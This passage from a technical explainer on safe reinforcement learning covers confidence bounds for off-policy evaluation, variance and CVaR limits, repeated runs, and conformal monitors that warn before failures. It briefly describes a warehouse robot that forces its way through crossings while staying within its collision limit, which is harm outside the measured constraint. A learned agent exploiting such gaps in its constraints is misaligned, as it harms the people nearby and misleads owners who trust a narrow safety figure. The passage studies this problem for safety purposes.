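where N is the number of episodes and R_max is the largest possible reward. For the earlier grid of 25 cells with four actions, setting δ′ to 0.025 would double a 5% limit to 10%. Keeping the extra loss to a tenth of the largest possible return would take about 63,000 episodes. That is a lot, but far less than the 33 million recordings of each action in each cell that the original theorem needed for the same precision. One step of the proof is informal. It treats the estimated policy as independent of the data, on the grounds that the dependence can only make the estimate closer.

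### A good average that includes serious accidents

Even a perfect estimate of a policy's average score doesn't show whether the policy occasionally causes a disaster. Suppose the warehouse's current policy scores 0.95 on every shift and never causes a serious accident. A faster candidate scores 0.98 on 99% of shifts and 0 on the other 1%, when it injures someone. The candidate's average is higher, at about 0.97.

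| | Current policy | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5% quantile | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Average of the worst 5% of shifts | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Average of the worst 1% of shifts | 0.95 | 0 |

If the constraint is that the average score must not fall, the candidate satisfies it and will pass with enough data. The 5% quantile, the score that separates the worst 5% of shifts from the rest, doesn't reveal the accidents either. The standard deviation does, and so do averages of the worst shifts, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

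An owner who has thought of the accidents can directly limit how often they happen, as with the limit on collisions. Showing with 95% confidence that they happen in fewer than 0.1% of shifts takes at least 2,995 accident-free shifts, even if the candidate itself was driving. Limiting the variance or CVaR helps protect against very bad outcomes without the owner having to list them all, but only if those outcomes lower the score.

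Standard importance sampling does not estimate these quantities correctly. Suppose every episode scores exactly 1, the behaviour policy goes at a single crossing half the time, and the candidate always goes. The weighted scores are 2 and 0, which have a variance of 1, but the candidate's true variance is 0. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, start instead from the formula

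$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbf{E}[\rho\,G^2] - \big(\mathbf{E}[\rho\,G]\big)^2$$

where G is the recorded return and ρ its importance weight. Squaring a single estimate of the average would square the weights and cause bias, so they estimate the average separately from two halves of the data and multiply the results. For an upper bound on the variance, they combine an upper bound on the first term with a lower bound on the second. A limit on variance has a drawback, though, because it also counts against a policy that is occasionally much better than usual.

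*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, by Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), covers the whole distribution of returns. The method estimates F(x), the probability that the candidate's return is at most x, by adding up the weights of the recorded episodes with returns that low:

$$\hat F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i \le x\}$$

The method then computes confidence intervals for F at several values of x. Since F never decreases as x increases, these intervals form a band that contains the entire true curve with probability at least 1 − δ. The method computes a lower bound on the average or CVaR from the least favourable curve in the band. All the bounds hold at once, so the owner can check as many quantities as they like without dividing δ among them.

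In simulations, the bounds on the average were about as tight as those from a method designed only for averages. The bounds on variance often needed about a tenth as much data as those from the specialised variance method. Quantities that depend on rare outcomes, such as CVaR, needed more data than the median. Like other importance sampling methods, this one performs poorly on long episodes.

The same band can allow for a limited change in the environment, even a sudden one. If the user can promise that F will change by at most ε at any point, the method widens the band by ε on each side. For a score between 0 and 1, this lowers the bound on the average by at most ε. But if ε is 0.01, a candidate with no accidents in the recorded data could still have an accident in 1% of later shifts. The user also cannot use the old data to check whether the promised ε is right.

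### Harm that nobody wrote down

A more basic objection is that all these bounds apply only to a quantity someone chose to measure. The robot described earlier, which forces its way through crossings, stays within its collision limit, and if it also delivers more packages, the algorithm will tend to choose its policy.

Thomas and colleagues reply that their framework solves a different problem, in which users know what they want to avoid but have no effective way to tell the algorithm.

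This argument defends the framework well against the alternatives of penalties and hand-picked sets of policies, which also miss harms that nobody considered, but it is a weaker reason to trust the returned policy. An owner who hears that a robot is "safe with 95% confidence" may stop watching for other problems, even though the figure covers only collisions.

Some harms are known but hard to put into a constraint. Because some definitions of fairness conflict, Giguere and colleagues advise working with experts and the people affected to choose one. Other harms appear only later. For example, a lending rule might treat two groups alike today but leave one worse off in five years. UMass' *AI Safety Research* lists the 2022 paper *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* as presenting the first method for guaranteeing long-term improvements in equity when nobody knows beforehand exactly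 how predictions affect later outcomes. The method still requires someone to choose which later outcome to measure.

### Running the algorithm many times

A failure limit of 5% applies to one run. If an owner runs the algorithm 20 times on independent data, the chance of at least one unacceptable policy can be as high as

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If the runs share data, the probability that at least one fails could be as high as 100%, by the union bound. The same calculation applies if a manufacturer has 20 customers who each run the algorithm once.

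The remedy is to divide δ among the runs, as the short-list design does among candidates. For an overall limit of 5%, each of the 20 runs gets a limit of 0.25%. With Hoeffding's inequality, each run then needs twice as many episodes for the same margin. An owner who doesn't know how many runs there will be can give run number k a limit of

$$\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These limits add up to δ however long the owner continues. By the twentieth run, the test needs about three times as many episodes as a single test at 5%.

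Dividing δ works only if each test is valid by itself, so the episodes used in one test must not influence which policy the next test examines. Using new episodes for every test requires a lot of data, and Chandak and colleagues reused old test data in SPIN instead. In their experiments, the resulting error was negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming that nothing changes, but they have no proof that it always is.

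Repeated runs can also lower the standard. Many of these algorithms only require a new policy to be no worse than the current one. If one run mistakenly accepts a policy with twice as many collisions, the next run compares its candidates with that policy and can correctly accept another that is just as bad. A fixed limit, such as one collision in a hundred episodes, avoids this problem.

### Warnings before a failure

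Most of these remedies require someone to anticipate what might go wrong. A monitor that runs alongside the policy can react to signs of danger that appear only during use. *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to add such a monitor to an existing policy. The user chooses how far ahead the warnings must come and how often a failure may happen without one. Katz and colleagues prove that, for any policy, the rate of failures without a warning stays below the chosen limit.

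A monitor that always gave a warning would meet any limit on missed warnings, so a useful monitor must also give few false alarms. Katz and colleagues' monitor came close to the lowest achievable false alarm rate in small tasks where that rate can be calculated. They also tested it on simulated walking humanoids and on quadcopters avoiding obstacles.

The proof assumes that the episodes used to set up the monitor are exchangeable with later ones, meaning that the order of the episodes does not affect their joint probability. Gradual wear or a new mix of shifts would break this assumption too. When Katz and colleagues deliberately broke it, the rate of failures without a warning rose fairly gradually. This experimental result is encouraging, but it is not a guarantee.

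A warning also has to leave enough time to act. Two seconds may be enough for a warehouse robot to brake before a crossing. A patient whose blood sugar is about to fall needs a much earlier warning, because injected insulin can't be removed.
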